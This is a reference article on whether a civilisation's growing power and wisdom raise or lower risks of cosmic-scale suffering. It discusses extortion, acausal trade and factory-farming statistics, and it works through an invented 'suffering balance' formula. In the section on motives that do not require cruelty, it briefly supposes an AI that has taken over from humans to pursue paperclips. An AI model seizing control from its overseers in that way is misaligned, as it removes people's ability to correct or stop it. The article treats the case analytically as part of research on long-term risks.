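# Does a civilisation's maturity raise or lower the risk of suffering at cosmic scale?

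## What the question asks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has ever existed on Earth. The idea belongs to the study of the long-term future, which has focused mostly on human extinction, but survival could also go very badly. A civilisation that settles other star systems would have vastly more matter and energy than one planet offers, and it could fill some of those systems with beings who suffer. It could also use the same capabilities to prevent suffering that would otherwise occur.

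The question is whether the risk of suffering at cosmic scale rises or falls as a civilisation matures. If it falls, people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to prevent suffering are largely on the same side, but if it rises, they may be working against each other. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because a measure that lowers one risk may raise another.

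Little has been written on the question. The literature began with a few comments in an online discussion in 2017, and much of the writing on s-risk since then comes from two small research groups that exist to reduce suffering. Most of it is essays and talks, with a handful of journal articles. Nobody has observed a civilisation spreading through space, so the arguments rely on analogy and reasoning about incentives.

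### What counts as an s-risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Significant here means relative to expected future suffering, excluding any that nobody can influence. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), based on a talk he gave, uses a fixed standard. The bad outcome must involve "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than Earth has seen so far.

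An event can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose we already expect enormous suffering in the future, all of it avoidable. An event that adds a thousandth to that total might far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, and so meet Daniel's definition, yet be too small a share of the total to meet the other definition. Daniel's definition is easier to apply to a changing civilisation because its benchmark stays fixed when expectations about the future change.

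Neither definition subtracts happiness from suffering. Althaus and Gloor count an event as an s-risk even if it creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. However, an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. By 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to DiGiovanni in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, and even that is too small to qualify.

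Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by how they come about:

- Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to produce suffering that nobody seeks. Factory farming is the model, and a future economy might repeat it on a far larger scale with artificial minds that learn through something like pain.
- Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the harm, as a sadist with advanced technology might.
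- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. If animals on many planets starve, sicken and eat one another as wild animals do on Earth, that is a natural s-risk. (If a civilisation carried the animals there while making the planets habitable, Baumann would call it incidental.)

Baumann worries least about natural risks, because nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth. He describes all his examples as informed guesses and says they may cover only a small fraction of the real possibilities.

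Daniel uses slightly different categories, namely malice, accident and conflict, and he thinks malice accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. He argues that parties competing for resources can cause suffering that they all dislike. If one of them carries out a threat, the suffering is deliberate, although nobody wanted it for its own sake.

These writers disagree about how likely s-risks are. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), treat s-risks as comparable to extinction in both likelihood and severity. Daniel claimed only that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. All of these estimates should be treated as judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

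How much an s-risk matters relative to other concerns depends on one's ethics. Suffering-focused views prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. In the milder versions that DiGiovanni describes, suffering weighs more than happiness, so it takes a much larger amount of good to make up for an increase in suffering. In stricter versions, no amount of good makes up for the worst suffering. Althaus and Gloor express the milder kind as an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. By a person's own standards, preventing extinction then improves the future only if she expects the ratio of happiness to suffering to be higher than her exchange rate. Someone who expects a ratio of 100 to 1 should welcome survival if her exchange rate is 10 to 1, but at a rate of 1,000 to 1 she has reason to regret it, or at least to work on the quality of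 the future before its length.

### Power and wisdom

People call a civilisation mature in two senses that are easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines one of them, technological maturity, as having nearly all the economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. This definition is about power, meaning the resources a civilisation controls and what it can do with them, so a civilisation could meet it and still treat other minds the way the meat industry treats chickens.

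The other sense of maturity is wisdom, which consists of moral understanding, sound strategy towards others, and the ability to act together on both. "Maturity" without a qualifier means both power and wisdom.

A civilisation's power and wisdom may not grow at the same rate. The Industrial Revolution made people far richer but, as DiGiovanni notes, also led to the suffering of billions of animals on factory farms. Althaus and Gloor conclude that technology's effect on animals has so far been negative. This one case from one planet shows that power can grow faster than wisdom, but not that it usually will.

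We can expect moral progress to lag somewhat behind technical progress, because people tend to suffer from their own technical mistakes, while their moral mistakes often harm others. When a bad bridge falls down, engineers learn from it. A farm that is terrible for its hens can stay profitable for decades because the hens cannot complain, vote or refuse to trade. Daniel describes a future version in which the first artificial beings able to suffer have no language, and their makers hurt them in great numbers without noticing.

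An agent or society can also have some parts of wisdom and lack others. Some of the agents behind Baumann's incidental s-risks would prefer to avoid the suffering but are unwilling to make the sacrifices that would require, so they act badly despite sound moral understanding. A skilled extortionist is excellent at strategy but has no compassion. A gentle society with no power would do little harm but could not help anyone beyond its own borders. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns in particular that technological capacity combined with moral indifference can end in moral catastrophe.

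### The young civilisation as culprit and as target

A young civilisation, weak and not yet wise, could matter to s-risk in two quite different ways.

A young civilisation could be a future cause of suffering at cosmic scale. It has motives to create suffering, or is careless enough to permit it, but lacks the means to do so at that scale. Rome staged gladiator fights for entertainment, but it could not have staged them on a million planets. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* names the capacity to create astronomical suffering as the simplest risk factor, one that arguably requires advanced technology. If young civilisations matter in this way, their weakness keeps them fairly harmless until they mature.

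The civilisation could also be a target of threats. If it strongly disvalues suffering wherever it occurs and might give in under pressure, others have a reason to threaten to create suffering unless it concedes something. Althaus and Gloor describe how, when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can use the prospect of terrible outcomes for extortion. The target need not have harmed anyone or be able to, but it must have something worth extracting, now or later, or the threat would be pointless.

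The debate began in 2017 with a remark whose author guessed that immature suffering-hating civilisations supply a good part of the incentive to create suffering while having almost no influence. The incentive is for others, who might gain by threatening these civilisations, and the civilisations lack the influence to prevent the suffering. Treating them as culprits who want to cause suffering, rather than as targets of threats, would change the conclusion, because a culprit becomes more dangerous as it gains power, while a target may become less dangerous if it also learns how to deal with threats.

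The threat might come from a rival faction or a neighbouring civilisation. Some participants in the debate also take seriously threats between parties who can never meet. They rely on the idea of acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can each reason about what the other would do. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange signals. One cares most about preventing suffering, the other about preserving ancient ruins. Each works out that the other is probably facing the same choice and reasoning about it in the same way. If their decisions are correlated closely enough, each can treat its own decision to devote a few resources to the other's cause, in its own region, as evidence that the other is doing the same, and both benefit.

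The idea behind acausal trade, which Baumann mentions in a footnote, is that on some theories of rational decision, correlated decisions may let us affect even regions that no physical influence can reach. Threats might in principle work this way too. Those theories are controversial, and nobody knows how large such effects would be, so a conclusion that depends on acausal trade is weaker than one that doesn't.

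### The suffering balance

Culprits, targets and rescuers all affect the total, and it helps to have one place to enter them. The suffering balance is this reference's own bookkeeping device, and the writers discussed here do not use it. For a single civilisation it is

**R × (b + d) + T − P**

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Resources the civilisation controls | Planets, energy, computing capacity |
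| b | By-product suffering per unit of resources | Workers or simulated minds that suffer as a side effect of production |
| d | Deliberate suffering per unit of resources | Cruelty, revenge, and threats that the civilisation's own factions carry out against one another |
| T | Suffering that others create to put pressure on the civilisation | An outsider carries out a threat after the civilisation refuses to pay |
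| P | Suffering elsewhere that the civilisation prevents | It stops another civilisation's cruelty, or relieves animals on a distant planet |

The total is positive if the civilisation adds more suffering to the universe than it removes, and negative if it removes more than it adds. It excludes happiness, as well as natural suffering that the civilisation finds and leaves alone, because the civilisation neither caused nor prevented that suffering. Someone with a strict suffering-focused view would therefore judge a civilisation almost entirely by this total, while for everyone else it is one consideration among several.

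Nobody knows the real values, but invented ones show how the terms interact. Suppose a young civilisation has R = 1 and b + d = 1, with T and P at zero, so that its balance is 1. It grows until it controls a million times the resources and becomes a thousand times gentler, so that b + d = 0.001. Its balance is now 1,000, so it does a thousand times more harm in total despite doing far less per unit of resources. To bring its balance to zero, it would have to prevent 1,000 units of suffering elsewhere, which is possible only if that much suffering exists and the civilisation can affect it. If the reachable universe is empty, P stays near zero however kind the civilisation is, unless acausal trade works.

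Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* objects that most writers on s-risk consider only the suffering human civilisation might cause, and overlook that it might also reduce s-risks from alien civilisations. The objection is sound, but it only leaves open whether human civilisation would increase or reduce suffering overall. The amount of suffering it might prevent remains as uncertain as the existence of the aliens.

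Because an s-risk is a risk, each term should be an average over possible futures, but that average can be far from the typical outcome. Suppose a civilisation with a million units of resources creates no deliberate suffering in 99 futures out of 100, and in the remaining one a cruel regime raises d to 10. The typical future contains no deliberate suffering, but the average is 100,000 units. The average of R × d equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of R and d, so multiplying the averages gives too low a figure if ruthless rulers are also better at seizing resources. Baumann treats malevolent traits in powerful individuals as a key aggravating factor, which is a reason to take the covariance seriously.

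Three views of maturity compete in the debate, and each is a claim about how these terms move.

On the view that mature civilisations reduce the risk, T falls and P rises as a civilisation that hates suffering gains power and wisdom, and these changes outweigh any increase in R × (b + d).

On the view that greater power increases the risk, R grows enough that R × (b + d) rises even if b and d fall, and lower T and higher P do not offset the increase.

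On the view that the danger lies between gaining power and gaining wisdom, R rises early, but b, d and T fall and P rises only once wisdom catches up, so the balance is worst in between.

The claim that maturity reduces the risk applies only to civilisations that hate suffering, while the claim about power is meant to apply to civilisations in general, including those that do not care about suffering. Both could be true, and the answer for our civilisation would then depend heavily on which sort it is likely to become.

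## The view that mature civilisations reduce the risk

The claim that maturity reduces the risk goes back to a June 2017 online discussion of a talk by Max Daniel, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. One participant had asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from then on. Another replied that he would first ask whether civilisations that hate suffering increase or decrease s-risk on balance. He guessed that mature ones decrease it, gave his reasons in one sentence, and added that he hadn't thought about the issue very much.

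That claim still matters because it bears on whether preventing extinction also helps to prevent suffering. The author noticed that if the opposite is true, and civilisations that hate suffering increase s-risk, people who hate suffering might make things worse by gaining resources or influence.

### Incentive and influence

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Civilisations that hate suffering give others a reason to threaten to create it. The threat would be useless against someone who didn't care.
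2. They also use whatever influence they have to prevent suffering.
3. Immature ones probably supply a significant part of the incentive, yet have almost no influence.
4. Sane mature ones add very little to the incentive, since threatening someone who reliably refuses gains nothing, and they have a lot of influence.
5. So mature ones reduce s-risk on balance.

The argument depends heavily on the word "sane". A rich civilisation that hates suffering and gives in whenever someone threatens it would be an ideal target for extortion, so the argument requires a civilisation to be wise as well as powerful, especially about strategy.

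The argument also depends on how harm and good are distributed within a group. Civilisations that hate suffering do harm by attracting threats and good by preventing suffering. If the young ones do most of the harm and the mature ones do most of the good, a young one improves its effect on the world by maturing, whether the group's overall effect is good or bad.

The third step is the weak one, because a civilisation with almost no influence has almost nothing worth extracting. Perhaps the threatener wants what the civilisation will own later. The author's other comments suggest how that could work. He thought we could mostly wait to make our civilisation harder to extort, unless we lose control of the AI systems we build and so commit ourselves to a particular, probably mistaken, theory of how to make decisions. A young civilisation that made such a mistake could leave its rich descendants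 unable to refuse a threatener's demands.

But this answer weakens the argument. A threatener who wants the mature civilisation's wealth must expect that civilisation to hand it over. Anyone who expected the young civilisation to grow up sane would expect it to refuse, and so would have little reason to threaten it. Young civilisations therefore attract many threats only if outsiders think a good number of them will remain likely to give in as they grow, and in that case step 4 applies to fewer mature civilisations than it seems to.

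### Two remarks that point the other way

Later in the same discussion, the author made two remarks that are hard to reconcile with his guess. He wrote that almost all s-risks arise precisely because some civilisations hate suffering. He also wrote that, for someone concerned only with suffering, having more mature civilisations is obviously bad, and that such a person would prefer the average one not to exist.

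The remark about the average civilisation is the easier of the two to reconcile with the guess, because the guess concerned only civilisations that hate suffering. These could have a good effect even if most mature civilisations have a bad one. An average mature civilisation may not care about suffering. Such a civilisation produces suffering as a by-product, relieves nobody else's, and may well make threats of its own.

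The remark about the origin of s-risks also fits this view, provided that young civilisations attract most of the threats. In an invented example, nine young civilisations that hate suffering each add 5 units of it to the universe by attracting threats, and one mature civilisation removes 8 units, for a net increase of 37. It would be fair to say both that hatred of suffering has caused a great deal of suffering here and that the mature civilisation reduces it.

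The author's later remarks are still in some tension with his earlier guess. He said it was not at all clear that the civilisation we would become after careful reflection would be better than a random one, which he took to be bad. His earlier guess implies that our civilisation would be better than a random one if we came to hate suffering. He didn't contradict himself, because a person can hold a weak guess and still think the matter is unclear, but the later remark shows that he put little weight on the guess.

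The claim that almost all s-risks come from threats against those who hate suffering seems doubtful, because many of the scenarios in the literature could happen even if nobody hated suffering and nobody made a threat. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines scientists simulating the evolution of animals on enormous numbers of planets, with most of the animals dying painfully soon after birth. Another case is the artificial minds that might repeat factory farming on a larger scale. DiGiovanni adds civilisations that never prioritise reducing unnecessary suffering.

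The author set such cases aside because he thought that even someone who cares only about suffering should care only about optimised suffering, meaning suffering designed to be as bad as possible for the resources used. Among the scenarios in Daniel's talk, he thought only conflict and the unforeseen were likely to produce it.

Whether that is right depends on how much worse designed suffering is than incidental suffering. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on processes that cause suffering as a by-product, and a thousandth of 1% on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on threats produces 10,000 times as much suffering as a unit spent on the other processes, the threats cause ten times as much suffering overall. If it produces only 100 times as much, the by-products cause ten times as much as the threats. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Another participant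 in the discussion, who worked on s-risks, expected most of the suffering in bad futures to be accidental and comparatively unoptimised.

If he was right, the first view loses much of its support. A mature civilisation would remove only a small part of the problem by no longer attracting threats, so the view would have to rely on the suffering that such a civilisation prevents.

### Preventing suffering elsewhere

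A civilisation could prevent suffering outside its own territory by going there, by bargaining with whoever is there, or, if acausal trade works, by reasoning about parties it will never meet. All three take resources, so young civilisations can do little. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* similarly argues that the power of superintelligent AI could help prevent suffering at this scale as well as cause it.

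The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for the most direct approach, sending probes to other planets to relieve the suffering of wild animals there. On his website, HedWeb, he admits that the idea sounds like science fiction. Tomasik likes the idea but has doubts. Extraterrestrial life, if it exists, may consist mostly of bacteria and plants, or of intelligent beings without emotions of the kind we care about. People also might not support the missions, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and others would not want to spend the energy unless they could also mine the planets.

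He also argues that a civilisation with the technology for rescue would find it even easier to spread wild animals and their suffering. More planets could probably support life than already have it, and a small capsule that seeds life is easier to send than a probe that can manage an ecosystem. But this only compares what is feasible, and a civilisation that hated suffering would presumably not send the capsules. It would also have as much reason as we do to doubt that there is anyone to rescue.

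A rescue mission against another civilisation would be harder than one to a planet of animals, because the other civilisation could resist. A war between two mature civilisations might cause more suffering than it stopped.

Trade can reduce suffering without war. Suppose an alien civilisation simulates evolving animals for science, and would learn 2% less if it left out the pain. A neighbour that hates suffering could offer goods or knowledge worth more to the aliens than the lost 2% in exchange for leaving it out, and both would be better off. Tomasik expects such gains between any two civilisations that value additional resources less the more they have, because each can give up something it values little for something it values much more. He also thinks greater intelligence might help civilisations find improvements that take few resources and harm nobody, and that we might persuade aliens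 to be more humane.

This assumes that we would be the more humane civilisation. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation, since we seem more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, perhaps because of parental care and trade. He concedes that any technological civilisation might share some of those causes. He also says that people generally prefer the morals they grew up with, so our own civilisation will look better to us than a random one.

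Ordinary trade is less speculative than acausal trade, since it requires only neighbours who suffer or cause suffering and who can communicate and keep agreements. We know of no such neighbours. Paying the aliens in the example to stop running painful simulations does some good, because they wanted to run them anyway. But others who learn that someone pays for restraint may start causing suffering, or threaten to, in order to be paid. A civilisation that trades generously but can't tell the two cases apart would prevent some suffering while encouraging more.

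Acausal trade could in principle reach much further, and the 2017 comment singled it out as a way for civilisations to use their influence against suffering. A mature civilisation would devote some of its resources to the goals of distant civilisations, expecting some of them to prevent suffering where they live in return. A young civilisation has little to offer and may not be capable of the reasoning that such trade requires.

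The size of the effect depends on how closely the decisions are correlated. In the simplest case, two civilisations each decide whether to spend one unit of resources on the other's goal. Suppose the first wants to reduce suffering, and deciding to spend its unit raises the chance that the other does the same by one percentage point. The first gives up a unit it could have used against suffering at home, so the trade reduces expected suffering only if a unit spent far away prevents more than 100 times as much suffering as one spent at home. That is possible, because a region where nobody has worked on suffering may offer ways to reduce it that take very few resources. If the increase were 50 percentage points, the distant unit would only need to be a little more than twice as effective.

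Tomasik makes the related point that if humans decide not to colonise space, some civilisations whose decisions are correlated with theirs may be slightly less likely to colonise it too. He thinks this point is probably quite weak because he assumes the correlations between civilisations on different planets are small. If so, acausal trade is probably weak as well, unless helping distant civilisations takes extremely few resources.

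Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most developed case for prevention in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They ask whether humanity's survival is good rather than whether maturity is, but part of their argument applies here. They argue that the universe may already contain suffering, or something else we would care about after more thought, and that our descendants might be able to do something about it. They mention acausal trade as one way, and suggest that we might also come to care about fundamental physics, or discover that we live in a simulation and can affect what lies outside it. They expect our descendants' preferences to resemble our own considered ones more often than they oppose them, so they think these powers would do good on average. On a rough estimate, they think the benefits of survival may well exceed the expected harm, even on strongly suffering-focused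 views.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the topic highly speculative and say that most of the expected benefit comes from possibilities nobody has thought of yet, which makes their estimate very hard to check. It is also unclear why unknown possibilities should favour prevention. Tomasik argues that most sources of immense power can create more suffering as well as more happiness. He thinks that if people discovered vast new computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. A civilisation that hated suffering would presumably be more careful, so his objection is much stronger against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim about our descendants in general than against the narrower 2017 claim. A critic of their article thought it too unlikely that our descendants would relieve more suffering than they cause, but agreed that the question was crucial and needed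 more research.

### A worked balance

The suffering balance, R × (b + d) + T − P, shows what must be true for the first view to hold. Every number in the table is invented. R is zero for the young civilisation because its resources are negligible at cosmic scale.

| Civilisation | R | b + d | T | P | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | any | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Mature | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | −8 |
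| Mature, but careless at home | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | +11 |
| Mature, but a tempting target | 100 | 0.01 | 20 | 10 | +11 |
| Ten times larger, with no more suffering in reach | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | +1 |
| Ten times larger, with ten times more suffering prevented | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | −89 |

The young civilisation adds 5 units of suffering by attracting threats and can't prevent any. When it matures, it produces 1 unit at home (100 units of resources × 0.01), attracts 1 unit through threats and prevents 10, for a balance of −8. This is the outcome expected under the 2017 argument. If the mature civilisation instead causes 0.2 units of suffering for each unit of resources, it produces 20 units at home and its balance becomes +11, which is worse than the +5 when it was young.

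In a case between these, maturity reduces the suffering that a civilisation adds, but the universe would still contain less suffering without that civilisation. With R, T and P as in the second row, this happens when b + d is between 0.09, where the balance is zero, and 0.14, where it equals the young civilisation's +5. At 0.1, for example, the balance is +1. "Mature civilisations reduce the risk" is then true compared with the same civilisation when young, but false compared with no civilisation. The question in the 2017 comment was about the existence of suffering-hating civilisations, so the author needed the stronger claim that the balance is below zero.

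The last two rows concern growth after maturity. By-product suffering can grow for as long as the civilisation does, but the civilisation can prevent only suffering that others would otherwise experience and that it can affect. A careful civilisation in a nearly empty region could therefore prevent more suffering than it causes at first, but end up causing more than it prevents just by continuing to expand.

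So the sign depends on several premises, and the author of the 2017 comment offered only his own judgement in support of those he stated:

- Threats make up a large share of s-risk. Otherwise T is small at every stage, and reducing it saves little.
- Outsiders have reason to threaten young civilisations, despite how little these own.
- A mature civilisation attracts few threats, although it has far more to give up.
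- It still hates suffering by the time it is powerful, and it keeps suffering at home low enough to offset the growth in its resources.
- There is suffering elsewhere that it can reach and that nobody else would have prevented.

The last premise seems the weakest, because it requires other sentient life or partners for acausal trade, and we have evidence of neither. Without that premise, a civilisation could at best bring its net effect on suffering close to zero. It might still cause less suffering than it did when it was younger, but it could not reduce suffering compared with a universe in which it never existed.

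### How much he thought s-risks mattered

The guess came from someone who did not consider s-risks the top priority. He estimated that they were about a hundred times less likely than other existential risks, such as extinction, and that the available ways of working on them directly were perhaps ten times less effective. By these estimates, an s-risk would have to be more than a thousand times as bad as extinction for work on s-risks to do more good than the same effort spent on preventing extinction.

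The participant he was answering thought it could be more than a million times as bad. The author agreed that anyone who believed this should work mainly on s-risks, but he rejected the method behind the number. He argued that a person unsure between moral views should average the badness of each outcome across those views and then take the ratio, rather than average the ratios that the views give.

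Averaging the ratios of badness can give a very different result from averaging the badness itself. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. On one, extinction has a badness of 1 and the s-risk 2 million. On the other, each has a badness of 1 million, because the loss of a good future matters enormously. The ratios are 2 million and 1, so their average is about a million. But the average badness is 1.5 million for the s-risk and about 500,000 for extinction, which makes the s-risk only three times as bad. Only the first figure exceeds the threshold of a thousand. The result depends on putting both views on one scale, which is disputed, and someone confident in a strict suffering-focused view doesn't need to average.

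He thought the best direct way to reduce s-risk was to make our civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, though he rated further research on the subject well above any direct work then known. He added that even people worried about s-risks might do somewhat better to spread a firm commitment to resisting extortion than to spread concern for suffering. By his argument, people who come to care more about suffering but still give in to threats attract more threats straight away, while they can't prevent suffering elsewhere until they have the power to do so.

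## The view that greater power increases the risk

The power that would let a civilisation prevent suffering elsewhere would also let it cause suffering on the same scale. A young civilisation lacks that power, however cruel its members are, but a mature one could cause such suffering even if nobody in it wanted to do harm.

Baumann (2017) takes factory farming as a precedent for greater power leading to greater suffering, but cautions that advanced technology makes everything easier, including things nobody will ever want to do. A civilisation's ability to cause enormous suffering is therefore little evidence that it would do so, unless it also had a motive.

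The case for this view is strongest if the universe contains no other sentient life, because a civilisation then can't offset the suffering it causes by relieving suffering elsewhere. It adds to the total unless it avoids causing any suffering, on every world it settles, for as long as it lasts. Carelessness about a small part of its activity would be enough to add a great deal.

Tomasik expects colonisation to increase suffering even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and our descendants were committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose a civilisation ended all wild suffering on a planet like ours and then used the star's entire output for computation. Total suffering would fall only if the computation involved less than one two-billionth as much suffering per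 unit of energy as the wildlife had. That may be achievable, since a computation can contain no suffering at all, and engineers have more control over their machines than anyone had over evolution.

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside any compromises that people worried about suffering might reach with everyone else. This is a personal estimate, and it leaves a substantial chance, about 30%, that colonisation would not increase suffering overall.

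### Technology among other risk factors

Baumann's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk treats advanced technology as one of four risk factors, meaning conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being disasters themselves. The other three are:

- Too little effort to prevent s-risks, because people don't see them coming, can't afford precautions while competing with one another, or don't care.
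- Weak security and law enforcement, so that nobody can stop those who want to do harm.
- Values that diverge widely, especially among hostile factions. This makes compromise difficult and raises the chance that some faction will want to hurt others.

Technology adds to the risk in two ways. It lets a civilisation spread through space, which multiplies the number of beings who could suffer, and some inventions can make suffering easier to produce or give people new reasons to produce it. Baumann's example is a simulation detailed enough to contain minds. He notes that the order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal for extinction but much less for s-risks, because a technologically mature civilisation has every possible technology, including the dangerous ones, and has to refrain from misusing them.

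Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one. One possible reason is that the suffering balance multiplies resources by suffering per unit of resources. A civilisation with R = 1 and b + d = 0.001 causes 0.001 units of suffering. If its resources grow a thousandfold, the total rises to 1 unit. If greater callousness instead raises b + d a hundredfold, the total rises to 0.1 units. If both happen, it rises to 100 units.

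The same multiplication means that good conditions elsewhere can make up for dangerous technology. Baumann thinks even a low level of concern for suffering could do a lot to reduce the risk in a society whose politics gave every group's values some weight. He says he doesn't consider advanced technology or space colonisation bad in itself. So his essay supports the claim that power increases how much suffering a civilisation can cause. The stronger claim, that power increases how much suffering we should expect, also needs some reason why a powerful civilisation would do things that cause suffering.

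### Motives that don't require cruelty

Tomasik describes three ways in which a civilisation could cause suffering in pursuit of something else.

The first is spreading wild animals. A civilisation might do this by terraforming other planets, which means making them habitable, so that it could live there. Tomasik estimates that terraforming would take thousands of years at least, while digital minds as intelligent as humans should take at most a few hundred years to develop and wouldn't need habitable planets. He is therefore more worried, in the long run, about people who seed distant planets with life for its own sake, which some of them regard as a moral duty. They would need only small capsules of living material and a way to send them, so a civilisation could do this long before it was mature. This is an exception to the claim that young civilisations are harmless. The suffering might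 come very late, though, since life on Earth took roughly three billion years to produce animals.

A civilisation would need much more power to simulate large numbers of minds in detail. It would have to understand minds well and harvest a good part of a star's energy. It might run such simulations for science, entertainment or strategy, or to keep simulated pets. A chess program plays out many possible continuations before it chooses a move, and Tomasik imagines an AI at war doing the same with whole battles, in enough detail that the simulated soldiers suffer. The suffering would be hard to leave out, because the AI would need to predict how frightened and injured soldiers would behave. However, planners often do well with crude models. For example, a general can predict that an army will run out of food without simulating anyone's hunger.

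Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger computation that work enough like pain in an animal's brain to count as suffering. He suspects that programs that learn from reward and punishment might contain them, and that any advanced AI might find such programs useful. A civilisation pursuing profit or power could create suffering subroutines with ordinary large-scale computing, without anyone knowing that the suffering existed. This mechanism therefore requires the least ill will of the three. It is also the most uncertain, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a system so unlike a brain can suffer.

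These motives don't depend much on what a civilisation ultimately wants. Tomasik considers an AI that has taken over from humans and cares only about making paperclips. It would still have reason to do experiments, plan for conflicts and run factories with intelligent machines, and any of these might involve suffering. Almost any large project calls for research, planning and labour, and this is the best reason to think that power alone is dangerous. But Tomasik shows only that such work could involve suffering, and nobody knows how much of it would.

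### Factory farming as a test

Unlike the suffering of simulated minds, the scale of factory farming can be estimated from existing data. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that about 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered for food in 2024. This was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Not all of these animals came from factory farms, but Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* cites an estimate, which it describes as uncertain, that 74% of land livestock live on them.

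Plant Based News reports a total of 8.6 billion for 1961, so the total has risen about tenfold, and the number of animals per person has risen from roughly three to eleven. The 1961 figure comes from a news site and not directly from the official series, but it fits the growth in poultry, which make up most of the total. In the G20 countries, the number of poultry killed for meat rose from about 5 billion in 1961 to 50 billion in 2020, according to *Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries*. The total excludes farmed fish. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, calculated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, about nine times as many as in 1990.

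A rising total is not enough to support the view that power increases the risk, because suffering per unit of production might have fallen. The number of animals per unit is a rough measure of this. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on farm animals, says that the world's consumption of animal products has grown fivefold since 1960. If slaughter grew tenfold, each unit now involves about twice as many deaths, largely because people have switched to chicken, and it takes more than 200 chickens to produce as much meat as one cow. Chickens live much shorter lives than cows, so it may be fairer to count the animals alive at any one time. *Defining a Farmed Animal* gives 35 billion for 2024, five times as many as in 1961, which matches the growth in consumption. The number of animals per unit did not fall on either count, but neither count measures how bad the animals' lives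 are.

People did care about this to some extent. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) describes a survey of British adults in which fewer than 13% found any of the listed farming practices acceptable. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* reports corresponding figures of 7% to 16% for Americans. People can condemn cages in a survey without paying more for eggs. Still, the results suggest that a society can cause suffering on a huge scale while most of its members disapprove of how it does so, which is worse news for the future than if the problem were confined to people who don't care.

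The case is weaker evidence about a society far richer than ours. The growth in poultry was smallest in France, Italy and Germany, and largest in Saudi Arabia, followed by Indonesia and South Korea. Faunalytics also finds that the yearly increase in slaughter has tended to shrink, and that the number of cattle killed in Europe is falling significantly. This would make sense if people stop wanting more meat once they can afford as much as they like. If so, a society a thousand times richer wouldn't kill a thousand times as many animals per person. But the levelling off of meat consumption offers little reassurance if the danger comes from simulations or suffering subroutines, because there is no limit as obvious as appetite on how much computation a civilisation would find useful.

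It is also unclear whether technology has increased animal suffering overall. Baumann mentions the argument that farms and cities have prevented a great deal of wild animal suffering by replacing habitats. If this effect outweighs the suffering caused by factory farming, technology has reduced animal suffering overall. He gives the effect little weight as a guide to the future because it was accidental, and a civilisation spreading to lifeless planets would find no habitats to replace.

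### Whether technology can make suffering unnecessary

People who cause suffering out of indifference don't want the suffering itself, so they will probably stop once they can get what they want without it. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, makes this argument about meat. People want the taste of meat, and they accept the suffering because factory farming is the cheapest way to produce it. If meat grown from cells becomes better and cheaper than meat from animals, even people who care very little about chickens will buy it. Gottlieb expects space settlement to speed up this switch, because raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical.

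Gottlieb's argument about substitutes for factory farming is a good answer to the claim that indifference combined with power leads to suffering, because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming kinder. A technologically mature civilisation would presumably also have the best possible substitutes. But Gottlieb concedes that factory farming is only one source of suffering and that his argument doesn't show the others would decline.

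The risk depends on whether suffering can be removed from a process without losing what the process is for. Meat could be produced without suffering, because the taste doesn't come from the animal's pain. In a simulation meant to find out how a creature in pain would behave, leaving out the pain might spoil the result. Suffering subroutines are an uncertain case, because nobody knows whether a program can learn as efficiently without anything resembling pain. If the painless method is even slightly worse, an indifferent civilisation will keep using the painful one, but a civilisation with a little compassion might accept a small loss. How much a rich civilisation cares about suffering therefore still matters, though less than it would if there were no good substitutes.

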